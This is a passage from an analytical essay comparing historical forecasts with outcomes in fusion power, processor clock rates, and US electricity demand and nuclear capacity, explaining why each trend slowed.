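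The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) was much more careful. It set out five levels of effort, called "Logics", and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration plant.

| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Might never be built | – |
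| II | Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

A slower programme would not have saved money, because it would have meant paying staff for more years. The planners treated Logic III as the reference case, but they also allowed for poor results. If they had to postpone a decision on the next large machine from 1979 to 1983, the demonstration plant would slip to 2004.

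These dates were more cautious than a simple extrapolation. Between 1969 and 1976 the triple product doubled about once a year, and extending that trend would have predicted reactor conditions by about 1987. The planners instead counted the machines that engineers would have to build one after another, and allowed years to design, build and test each one.

Congress wrote the turn-of-the-century date into law with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980. The U.S. Code still lists a "national goal" of operating a demonstration plant at that time. The law also called for spending to double within seven years, after inflation. In 1990 a government advisory panel moved the date to 2025, again on condition that the budget roughly doubled. In 1998 laser fusion researchers presented a plan that put the decision to build their own demonstration plant around 2023. According to Dean, the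 roadmap that eventually combined the two approaches had no timetable.

### Whether money explains the delay

Fusion researchers often reply that the forecasts failed because governments never funded the plan. The budgets partly support this. The reference plan, Logic III, called for $746 million in 1990, and the slower Logic II called for $613 million, both in 1978 dollars. The actual budget was $318 million in 1990 dollars, or roughly $160–190 million in 1978 dollars, depending on the price index. This was about a quarter of the Logic III figure and less than a third of the Logic II figure.

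The gap then widened when Congress approved 40% less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The advisory panel had wanted $620 million for that year, but the programme received $244 million. Congress also ordered the department to shut down TFTR, the American machine that held the triple-product record. Of the five cases in the 1976 plan, actual spending came closest to Logic I, in which a power plant might never be built.

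The planners made the 1998 date conditional on funding that the government did not provide, so it can't fairly be counted as a failed unconditional forecast. They can still be criticised for treating Logic III as the reference case, since forecasting fusion power in 1976 also required forecasting how much money Congress would provide.

The budget comparison cannot show that full funding would have produced a plant by 1998. Dean argues that a later American machine, cancelled at the design stage, would probably have achieved ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the fuel hot without outside heating, by 2004. Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, so he knows the programme well but is not a neutral source.

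Projects that did get their money were late too. Planners expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982, and its best gain, in 1994, was only 0.28. In 2004, Dean reported that the target date for ignition at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a multibillion-dollar laser in California, was around 2010. NIF did not produce more fusion energy than its laser delivered until December 2022, about twelve years later than planned. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but these cases make it hard to believe that the planned dates would have been met.

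### Why the record stopped rising

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is meant to reach a triple product of 7,400, about nine times TFTR's record. Comparing Wurzel and Hsu's figures for the two machines shows where the increase has to come from.

| | TFTR, 1995 | ITER, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (keV) | 43 | 20 |
| Density (10²⁰ nuclei per m³) | 0.66 | 1.0 |
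| Confinement time (seconds) | 0.28 | 3.7 |

TFTR was already hotter than a reactor needs to be, and ITER's density is only one and a half times TFTR's. Nearly all the improvement must come from holding the heat thirteen times longer. Heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma, so ITER's designers made the plasma about ten times the volume of JET's, the largest in the table. Stronger magnets also help, but those available in the 1990s were not enough on their own. In ITER's article on the road to Geneva, a staff member says that progress had "sort of saturated" with existing technology and that this was why the partners were building the new machine.

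A forecaster who extended the 1.7-year doubling time from 1995 would have expected a triple product of 6,000 by about 2000, but the next machine took decades. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began designing ITER together in 1988. CERN's *Fusion lecture 2* describes their first full design as very expensive but capable of reaching ignition. After the United States withdrew, the others settled on a less ambitious machine at half the cost. The United States rejoined in 2003, and the partners chose the French site in 2005.

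In *What will we learn from ITER*, Lister and Weisen (2005) expected ITER's construction to take ten years and cost about €500 million a year. The official schedule has slipped repeatedly since.

| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Start with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

In the eighteen years from 2006 to 2024, ITER's planned start slipped by eighteen years. The dates are not fully comparable, because under the latest schedule ITER will start as a more complete machine. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, jokes that the goal of fusion power recedes "at least one year per year" and estimates that ITER's cost has risen from about $5 billion to $25 billion. Manheimer is a retired naval physicist who wants the United States to move money from tokamaks to lasers. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026)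 acknowledges that ITER kept interest in fusion alive and trained people, but argues that it tied up money and talent that newer approaches needed.

Existing machines improved in other ways. JET released a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment in 2023. The gain was only 0.37, compared with the 0.63 JET had reached in 1997, because the team was practising long, steady operation for ITER. In early 2025 the Chinese tokamak EAST held a plasma for almost 18 minutes and the French tokamak WEST held one for 22. That May the German device Wendelstein 7-X, whose twisted magnets avoid some of a tokamak's instabilities, sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds. A power plant would need to sustain its plasma for long periods, but none of these results broke the 1995 record.

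### Laser fusion passes breakeven

NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. Its best gain, the ratio of fusion energy released to laser energy delivered, was only 0.03 in 2019 and 0.09 in February 2021, but jumped to 0.69 that August. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released 3.1, for a gain of 1.5. The record rose to 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025.

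Forecasters would not have predicted this jump from the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu give the same value for a shot in June 2017 as for the one in August 2021, although the second had more than twenty times the gain. In 2021 the fuel was more than twice as hot, and helium from the first reactions heated it enough to set off many more. The triple product is a good measure of progress toward ignition, but close to the threshold a small improvement can change the result greatly. A forecaster watching NIF's gain before 2021 could easily have concluded that it would never reach 1.

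NIF is still far from being a power plant. Its lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even the best shot returned only about 3% of that energy as heat. NIF was built mainly for nuclear weapons research. It can fire at full power roughly once a day, whereas a laser power plant would have to fire several times a second.

### Private companies

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is making the most direct attempt to beat the old tokamak record. Its SPARC machine uses newer superconductors to make a stronger magnetic field, so it can be much smaller than ITER. Wurzel and Hsu's compilation lists 2027 as its date, and the design figures there imply a triple product of about 6,200. The company has also announced a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Another American company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.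 None of these dates had arrived by late 2026.

Other companies have published much lower triple products. Tokamak Energy reached 6.3 in 2022, Zap Energy 1.2 in 2022 and TAE Technologies 0.23 in 2021. At the historical doubling time of 1.7 years, Tokamak Energy would need about 17 years to get from 6.3 to 6,000. The companies' target dates therefore depend on progress much faster than the historical trend. Wurzel and Hsu noted in 2021 that companies accept lower triple products at the start because they expect their designs to lead to cheaper power plants.

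### From plasma to power plant

Most of the forecasts were wrong about how progress on a physical measure would translate into a working plant. The triple product improved about as fast on average as Moore's law for a quarter of a century, yet Bhabha's date was too early by at least 51 years and the 1976 reference date by at least 28. The 1976 planners listed 21 requirements for a demonstration plant, and only four concerned plasma physics. A rising triple product was little evidence of progress on the other 17, which included making tritium, finding materials that could withstand the neutrons, maintaining the plant and producing electricity at an acceptable price.

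The comparison with Moore's law also leaves out differences in funding. Chipmakers could sell each generation of chips to help pay for the next. Nobody could sell a tokamak that fell short of a power plant, so each new generation needed a decision by governments to spend more. Once the next machine was too expensive for any one country, that decision took almost twenty years.

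## Processor clock rates

A processor times its instructions with a clock signal. Its clock rate is the number of times that signal repeats each second, in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 MHz in 1993, and the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz in late 2000. The fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and then clock rates almost stopped rising. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts. The industry predicted far too little growth in the years before the slowdown, then far too much just as it began.

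Clock rate is easy to confuse with transistor count, the subject of Moore's law. Transistors are the switches that do the computing, and a chip can have more of them without a higher clock rate. How fast a processor runs a program depends on both its clock rate and the number of instructions it completes per cycle. All of these measures rose together in the 1990s, so they looked like a single trend.

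### Forecasts that were too low

In 1989 a group of Intel engineers predicted what processors would be like in 1996 and 2000. In *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996), Albert Yu, who then ran Intel's microprocessor business, compared those forecasts with what had happened so far and made new ones. The table adds the Pentium 4's figures from AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*.

| | Clock rate (MHz) | Transistors (millions) | Instructions per second (millions) |
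|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 forecast for 1996 | 150 | 8 | 100 |
| Actual, 1996 | 200 | 6 | 400 |
| 1989 forecast for 2000 | 250 | 50 | 700 |
| 1996 forecast for 2000 | 900 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Actual, late 2000 | 1,500 | 42 | – |
| 1996 forecast for 2006 | 4,000 | 350 | 20,000 |

Intel's engineers forecast transistor counts for 2000 closely, even eleven years ahead, but their 1989 forecast of clock rate was too low by a factor of six. By 1996 Yu had more than tripled the clock rate forecast, and the actual rate in 2000 was still two-thirds higher than the new figure. That figure comes from the article's table; the text gives a lower one, about 700 MHz.

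Yu's forecast of 4 GHz for 2006 was almost exactly right, but clock rates did not rise at the steady pace it implied. Going from 200 MHz to 4 GHz in ten years means doubling every 2.3 years. Clock rates actually doubled every 1.4 years until 2000, more slowly until 2004, and then hardly rose, so the forecast would have looked too low in 2000.

In November 1996, Intel's chief executive said that a chip in 2011 could have a billion transistors and run at 10 GHz (Grove, 1996, *Keynote Transcript*).

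### The 10 GHz forecast

Four years later, in December 2000, Intel brought that date forward. It announced a very small experimental transistor and said it would use the transistor to build 10 GHz processors "in the next five to 10 years" (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). People usually remember only the early end of that range, 10 GHz by 2005. The hardware site AnandTech used that date in a headline, and its list of facts from Intel describes the 10 GHz chips as ones readers would know well by 2005.

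AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* also explains why the forecast seemed reasonable. Intel's previous processor design had started at 150 MHz in 1995 and looked likely to end near 1.3 GHz, almost nine times as fast. If the Pentium 4's design improved by a similar factor, 8 to 10 GHz within five years was not "too far fetched". The argument relied on a single earlier design, but it didn't require growth to speed up. Clock rates had to double every 1.8 years to go from 1.5 to 10 GHz by the end of 2005, somewhat slower than in the late 1990s, or only every 3.7 years to get there by the end of 2010.

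Both dates passed without a 10 GHz processor. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4.

Other forecasts from the same period were even higher. In February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger, who led Intel's processor architecture, predicted clock rates of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger 2001). In June, Intel (2001) announced that it would build chips approaching 20 GHz in about 2007, more than five times the clock rate its processors reached.

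Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that part of a processor had run at 10 GHz in Intel's laboratory. The corresponding part of a Pentium 4 already ran at twice the chip's official clock rate, so at the same ratio the laboratory result implied a processor of only 5 GHz.

### The industry roadmap

Chipmakers and their suppliers also made forecasts together. Industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set out what each part of the industry would have to achieve over the next fifteen years. The table shows the clock rates in three editions, in GHz. The 1999 figures come from Robertson (2001), *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*; the 2001 figures from Kahng (2002), *ITRS-2001 Overview*;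 and the 2007 figures from ITRS (2007), *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary*.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | – |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| 2022 | – | – | 14.3 |

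The 1999 edition's forecast for 2005 was only about 9% too high, measured against the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. The 2001 edition's forecast for the same year was 36% too high. Its forecast for 2016 was too high by a factor of more than five, even compared with a 5.5 GHz IBM mainframe chip that an AnandTech reader mentioned that year.

The roadmap's 2001 edition already assumed a slowdown. Clock rates had been doubling about every two years, and it projected a doubling roughly every three years until 2010 and every five after that. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, also showed a more pessimistic scenario, in which engineers found no new ways to raise the clock rate beyond shrinking the transistors. It started from 0.6 GHz in 1999, with a doubling every four years until 2005 and every six years afterwards. This gives 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the actual figure, and the scenario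 would have looked badly wrong for most of the decade after its publication. But it gives 4.8 GHz for 2014, close to the 5 GHz of the fastest desktop chip then on sale.

In 2007 the roadmap's authors cut the long-run growth rate from about 17% a year to about 8%. They explained that clock rates had recently slowed and that designers would have to keep each chip below about 200 watts. Even this was far too optimistic. Growth of 8% a year from 4.7 GHz in 2007 gives

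4.7 × 1.08¹⁷ ≈ 17 GHz

in 2024, almost three times the 6.2 GHz of Intel's fastest desktop chip. The old rate of 17% would have given nearly 70 GHz. Actual growth from the same starting point was about 1.6% a year. The authors had noticed the slowdown, understood its cause and halved their growth rate, but they still expected the trend to continue in a weaker form.

### Why smaller transistors used to run faster

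For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. The rule behind this is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) applies it to one generation of chips, in which every transistor dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size.

A transistor switches by moving electric charge, which equals the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) multiplied by the voltage. When the transistor's dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their original size, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its original value. If engineers lower the voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the charge falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half. The current falls only to 0.7 times its original value, so moving the charge takes 0.7 times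 as long. The clock can therefore run 1/0.7 times as fast, an increase of 43%.

The power that a circuit uses for switching follows the formula

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. With Dennard scaling, power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the power per square centimetre doesn't change. The last column shows what happens if the voltage stays the same.

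| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock rate | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per square centimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

Voltage matters so much because power is proportional to its square. Intel's 1993 Pentium ran at 5 volts and the 2000 Pentium 4 at 1.7. At the same capacitance and clock rate, that drop would cut power by a factor of almost nine.

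Borkar found that clock rates had doubled with each generation, which was faster than Dennard's rule allowed. Most of the extra speed came from designers dividing the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, as on an assembly line. Each clock cycle then had to last only as long as one step. Kahng attributed the increase in each generation to faster transistors and shorter steps, which each multiplied the clock rate by about the same factor.

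Designers could not keep shortening the steps, because each step needs some time to hand its result to the next, and in a very short step the handover takes up most of the cycle. Longer assembly lines also lose more work when the processor has to restart, for example after wrongly guessing the next instruction. *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (The Register, 2001) mocked the Pentium 4 because its 19-step assembly line had produced benchmark results no better than the Pentium III's.

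The extra speed also added heat. If the clock rate doubles with each generation while everything else follows Dennard's rule, power per square centimetre rises by 40% each time.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, rises above a threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold, or the transistor carries too little current to switch quickly. Engineers therefore had to lower the threshold to keep lowering the supply voltage.

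A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to get through. That energy depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor, so leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. Borkar assumed a tenfold increase for every 80-millivolt drop at 30 °C, and estimated that a chip's leakage power would grow about fivefold with each generation, while Dennard's rule kept its switching power constant. Leakage had been too small to matter in earlier chips, but at that rate it would soon use much of the power. Leakage also increases with temperature, so a hot chip wastes more power and becomes hotter still. Electrons were also starting to tunnel through the layer that insulates the gate, which was only a few atoms thick.

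The clock rates in the 2001 roadmap depended heavily on solving these problems. It projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.05, with a hundredfold increase in leakage from each transistor. The 2007 edition listed a supply voltage of 1.1 volts for that year. Since power depends on the square of the voltage, a chip at 1.1 volts uses about two and a half times as much power as the same chip at 0.7 volts and the same clock rate. Designers who could not remove the additional heat had to accept lower clock rates.

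Better cooling could raise the limit, but few buyers would pay for it. The 200 watts in the ITRS forecast was an estimate of what was affordable, and people who spend more on cooling can run chips faster. As with aircraft, rising costs capped speeds well before they reached any absolute physical limit.

### Warnings from inside Intel

Intel's engineers had described the main problem, power consumption, in print before the company made its boldest forecasts. Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, calculated in 1999 that if chips kept growing in area and their clock rates kept doubling with each generation, a processor's power would rise from about 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Some chips already produced more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate.

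Gelsinger repeated the warning at a large chip conference in February 2001, saying "business as usual" would not work. He warned that if designs did not change, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the Sun's surface five years later, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). The next day, speakers from Sun Microsystems and IBM made fun of the comparison and described their own low-power designs.

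Gelsinger also pointed out in the paper that higher clock rates were becoming less useful. Processor clock rates had risen fiftyfold, while the time needed to fetch data from main memory had barely changed. As a result, the number of instructions a processor could have executed while it waited for data had grown from a few to hundreds.

Yet the same paper ends with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. Gelsinger had helped write the 1989 forecast and recalled that it had seemed bold but proved much too low, so he decided to be bold again. He had correctly argued that the trend could not continue as before, but he seems to have given more weight to his experience with past forecasts.

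The warnings also left open which trend would end. A 2,000-watt chip was absurd, so the clock rate, the voltage, the size of the chip or the way designers used its transistors had to change. Borkar recommended smaller chips and lower voltages. Gelsinger recommended several processors on one chip and special circuits for common tasks. Readers could have accepted every number in both papers and still expected clock rates to keep rising.

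### Targets and predictions

The roadmap's defenders can reply, with good evidence, that its clock rates were targets. Kahng described the document as setting requirements for the industry's suppliers, and listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions. The roadmap marked in red any requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. A target that is too high may also do less harm than one that is too low, since a single supplier who isn't ready can delay a whole generation of chips.

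But the ITRS also presented its roadmap as a forecast. The foreword to *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) states that it "predicts the main trends" in the industry over fifteen years. In 2007 the ITRS lowered the roadmap's clock rates because actual chips had slowed down, as one would revise a prediction. The fairest reading is that the figures were only partly a forecast, so the 28.8 GHz for 2016 should count for less than an unconditional forecast that missed by as much. The defence doesn't apply to Intel's statements about 10 and 20 GHz, because Intel was telling the public what it would build, although it also had an interest in making its future products sound impressive.

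The case also shows that coordination has limits. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap, and the industry organised its research and investment around it. This helped keep transistors shrinking, but it did not produce a transistor that leaked less at a low threshold voltage.

### What kept growing

Transistor counts continued to rise after clock rates stalled. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives 42 million transistors for an Intel processor in 2001 and 1.7 billion for one in 2005. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the later chip was a server processor with a very large built-in memory. But Intel was still doubling the number of transistors in a given area every two years (Intel, 2006). In June 2001, the company had announced that it planned to start making chips with its 45-nanometre process in about 2007. It did so on time, but the clock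 rate it forecast in the same announcement was wrong by a factor of five.

Unlike its clock-rate forecasts, the roadmap's transistor forecasts eventually proved too low. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) assumed that the number of transistors on a processor would double only every three years, and forecast 6.2 billion for a mass-market chip in 2020. Apple's M1, a laptop chip released that year, had 16 billion. The M1 includes a graphics processor and other circuits that the forecasters may not have counted, but the forecast was still clearly too low.

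Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Gelsinger had explained in 2001 that a more elaborate single core with twice the area typically ran only about 1.4 times as fast, whereas two simple cores could do almost twice the work if the work could be divided. Slower cores can also run at a lower voltage. If halving the clock rate lets designers lower the voltage by 20%, for example, two slow cores can match one fast core while using about a third less power.

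The gain from extra cores depends on the software. Some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin, and extra cores don't speed those up. If a fifth of a program's work is like this, no number of cores can make the program more than five times as fast. The end of rising clock rates affected people who ran such programs much more than companies whose servers handled thousands of separate requests.

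Graphics chips gained the most from additional transistors because graphics involves many calculations that do not depend on one another. Gelsinger had predicted that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations a second. In 2008 AMD released the Radeon HD 4870, whose graphics chip had 956 million transistors and could perform 1.2 trillion operations a second on suitable work, but ran at only 750 MHz.

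## Electricity demand and nuclear power

US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, doubling about every ten years. Utilities ordered power plants, including more than 200 nuclear reactors, expecting that growth to continue. Growth fell to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982, and utilities cancelled about a hundred of the reactors. The mistaken demand forecasts cost electricity customers, taxpayers and investors billions of dollars, whereas the failed forecasts of aircraft speed and clock rates mostly embarrassed the people who made them.

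### Demand forecasts in the 1970s

A nuclear plant could take ten years or more to license and build, so utilities had to decide what to build long before they knew how much power customers would want. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), reports that most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending a trend line, without accounting for economic growth or the price of electricity. A utility that planned for 7.1% annual growth expected demand to double in ten years. If demand grew by 2.6% a year instead, it rose by only 29%, and the utility had planned for about half as much power again as it needed.

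In 1956 the United Nations projected that the world would use 5,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the first figure was 7% too low and the second almost 49% too high. The UN had expected growth to slow from more than 7% a year before 1975 to about 5.5% afterwards, but actual growth after 1975 was almost two percentage points below that forecast.

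American utilities revised their forecasts every year through the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collected the forecasts for nine regions in *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The forecasts cover peak demand, the highest demand of the summer, which determines how many plants a utility needs. The third column of the table gives the simple average of the nine regions' forecasts. The last column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by averaging the previous ten years' growth, assuming demand grew 7.1% a year up to 1973 and 2.6% a year afterwards.

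| Forecast made in | Period covered | Forecast growth (% a year) | Average of previous ten years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1973–78 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 1975 | 1976–85 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 1977 | 1978–87 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1979 | 1980–89 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1981 | 1982–91 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The two columns are close from 1975 to 1979. Utilities used various methods, so this doesn't prove that they averaged ten years of data, but it suggests why their forecasts stayed too high for so long. Each slow year replaced only one fast year in a ten-year average, so planners needed most of a decade to accept slow growth as normal. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes the resulting projections, which NERC lowered every year and which still proved too high.

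Government forecasts of total energy use were also too high. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, report that the last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. In 1975 one of the forecasters cut this to 172. The actual figure was 103, so the revision removed less than a third of the error.

### Nuclear capacity

Forecasters expected nuclear power to grow much faster than electricity as a whole because they thought it would replace coal and oil. Nuclear capacity is usually given in gigawatts (GW), and a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives the forecasts of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The table compares them with what countries built.

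| Forecast for 2000 | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW, approximate) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AEC, December 1974 | 850–1,400 | 100 | 8.5 to 14 times |
| World, AEC, December 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 350 | 7 to 11 times |
| World, IAEA reference case, 1975 | 3,600 | 350 | 10 times |

Goodman and Krymm also gave a world figure of 5,300 GW, but this was a hypothetical maximum they used to test whether there would be enough uranium. According to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), the AEC's successor lowered the minimum forecast for the United States from 850 to 625 GW in 1975. The revised minimum was still more than six times the actual capacity.

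The IAEA's reference case assumed that growth in nuclear capacity would slow. World nuclear capacity had doubled every 2.7 years between 1965 and 1975, from 7 GW to 92 GW, and the forecast assumed a doubling every 4.7 years from then on. The forecast was still too high by a factor of about 10, because it overestimated total generating capacity by a factor of about 2.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of about 4. It expected nuclear plants to make up about 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was roughly 3,400 GW, and the nuclear share was about 10%.

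Forecasts did not necessarily improve with experience. American forecasts of 1980 nuclear capacity rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 150 GW in 1970, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. The country had about 52 GW in 1980, so the 1962 forecast was the closest.

The 1967 forecast for the European Economic Community that Muehlhauser quoted in the review for Open Philanthropy was also far too high. It expected "installed power" to grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The wording doesn't mention nuclear power, but nothing else fits. The Community's power plants of all kinds had many times that capacity in 1970, while its nuclear plants reached only 20,600 megawatts by 1975, even after three more countries had joined. The forecast implies annual growth of

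(370,000 ÷ 3,700)^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 16.6%

In 2000 the six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. This was a quarter of the forecast, even though their capacity had grown from 3,700 megawatts at about 11% a year for thirty years. Most of the capacity in 2000 was in France, which had 57,400 megawatts by the end of 1996, according to the American Physical Society.

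### Why growth slowed

The average inflation-adjusted price of electricity in the United States had fallen for twenty years, but from 1970 to 1982 it rose by about 4% a year, or 60% in total. Part of the increase came from fuel, especially after the oil shock of 1973–74. Fuel costs rose from 15% of utilities' operating revenue in 1967 to 33% in 1979.

High prices encouraged people to buy more efficient appliances and insulate their buildings, and governments began to set efficiency standards. These changes reduced demand more than forecasters expected, even when they predicted prices correctly. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed roughly correct oil and electricity prices for 2000, but their forecast of total energy use was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite the explanation that such models could not represent the new technology people develop when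 energy is expensive.

The economy also grew more slowly than planners had assumed. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, cites this slowdown and higher prices as causes. But slower economic growth cannot explain the whole change in demand growth, because electricity demand grew about twice as fast as the economy in the 1960s but only about as fast in the 1970s.

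Nuclear plants also became more expensive to build. Adjusted for inflation, plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Utilities had to borrow more just as interest rates rose and their credit ratings fell. They also risked a vicious circle in which expensive plants raised electricity prices, reducing demand and leaving fewer sales to pay for the plants.

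Regulators kept changing safety rules as operating reactors revealed new problems, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a ten-month halt in new operating licences. Public opposition added to the delays. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until the industry solved its waste problem, and state authorities refused permission for six reactors that utilities had ordered.

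In the EIA's study, utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the 100 reactors they cancelled between 1972 and 1982, financial constraints for 44, regulation for 37 and cheaper alternatives for 18. These counts are a rough guide to how much each cause mattered, because the categories overlap and companies may prefer to blame regulators rather than their own planning. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also listed the drop in demand growth first among the causes.

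### What planners could have known

Some causes of the slowdown in electricity demand were visible before the oil embargo, though no chart of demand could have shown the embargo itself coming. By about 1970, utilities' operating costs had stopped falling and their earnings had begun to suffer. Falling prices had helped demand grow for decades, so planners had reason to ask what would happen when prices stopped falling, but they could not answer that by extending a trend line that left out price.

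Planners could also have checked how close each use of electricity was to saturation. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that electricity demand from air conditioning there had little room left to grow, and correctly predicted a slowdown. Craig and colleagues point out that the argument could still have failed if people had built larger houses or kept them cooler.

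In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity was growing by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. The trend could not have continued indefinitely, because a share of 50% in 2000 growing by 2.6% a year would exceed 100% after 2027.

In 1975, Goodman and Krymm listed financing, licensing and public acceptance as constraints on nuclear power and admitted that they could not quantify several of them. Like the Intel engineers who warned about heat while forecasting 20 GHz, they understood the problems but did not reduce their forecast nearly enough.

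The planners' most avoidable mistake came after 1974. They could not have known that year whether the slowdown in demand growth would last, but by 1978 they had several years of evidence and were still forecasting nearly twice the growth they had been seeing.

### What the cancelled plants cost

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors totaling 110 GW, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. The EIA estimated that utilities had spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly 7% of their total spending on power plant construction since 1972. Regulators usually let them recover most of this money from customers and through lower taxes, and shareholders paid the rest.

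The figure leaves out plants that utilities finished but did not yet need. Utilities normally keep spare capacity for breakdowns and unusually hot days. This reserve grew from about 21% of peak demand in 1973 to a high of about 37%, as plants ordered during the boom came into service. However, the EIA argued that finishing many of the cancelled reactors would have saved customers money by replacing plants that burned expensive oil and gas.

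The worst failure was in the Pacific Northwest. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sold power from the region's dams, announced a plan with local utilities to build 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council describes the demand forecasts behind such plans as "straight-line thinking". The forecasts were also circular. Bonneville prepared them for many small utilities, which passed them to a regional committee. The committee added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville, so the agreement between its figures and Bonneville's was little independent evidence for either.

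Bonneville repeatedly warned of shortages, and in 1976 it formally notified its customers that it might be unable to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. That year 88 public utilities backed two more reactors for the Washington Public Power Supply System, which had already started building three. Costs rose far above the estimates and demand fell short of forecasts. The Supply System stopped work on both reactors in 1982, when one was about a quarter complete and the other about a sixth, according to POWER Magazine (2018). The next year it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds (Martorelli, 2022). It eventually finished only one of the five reactors.

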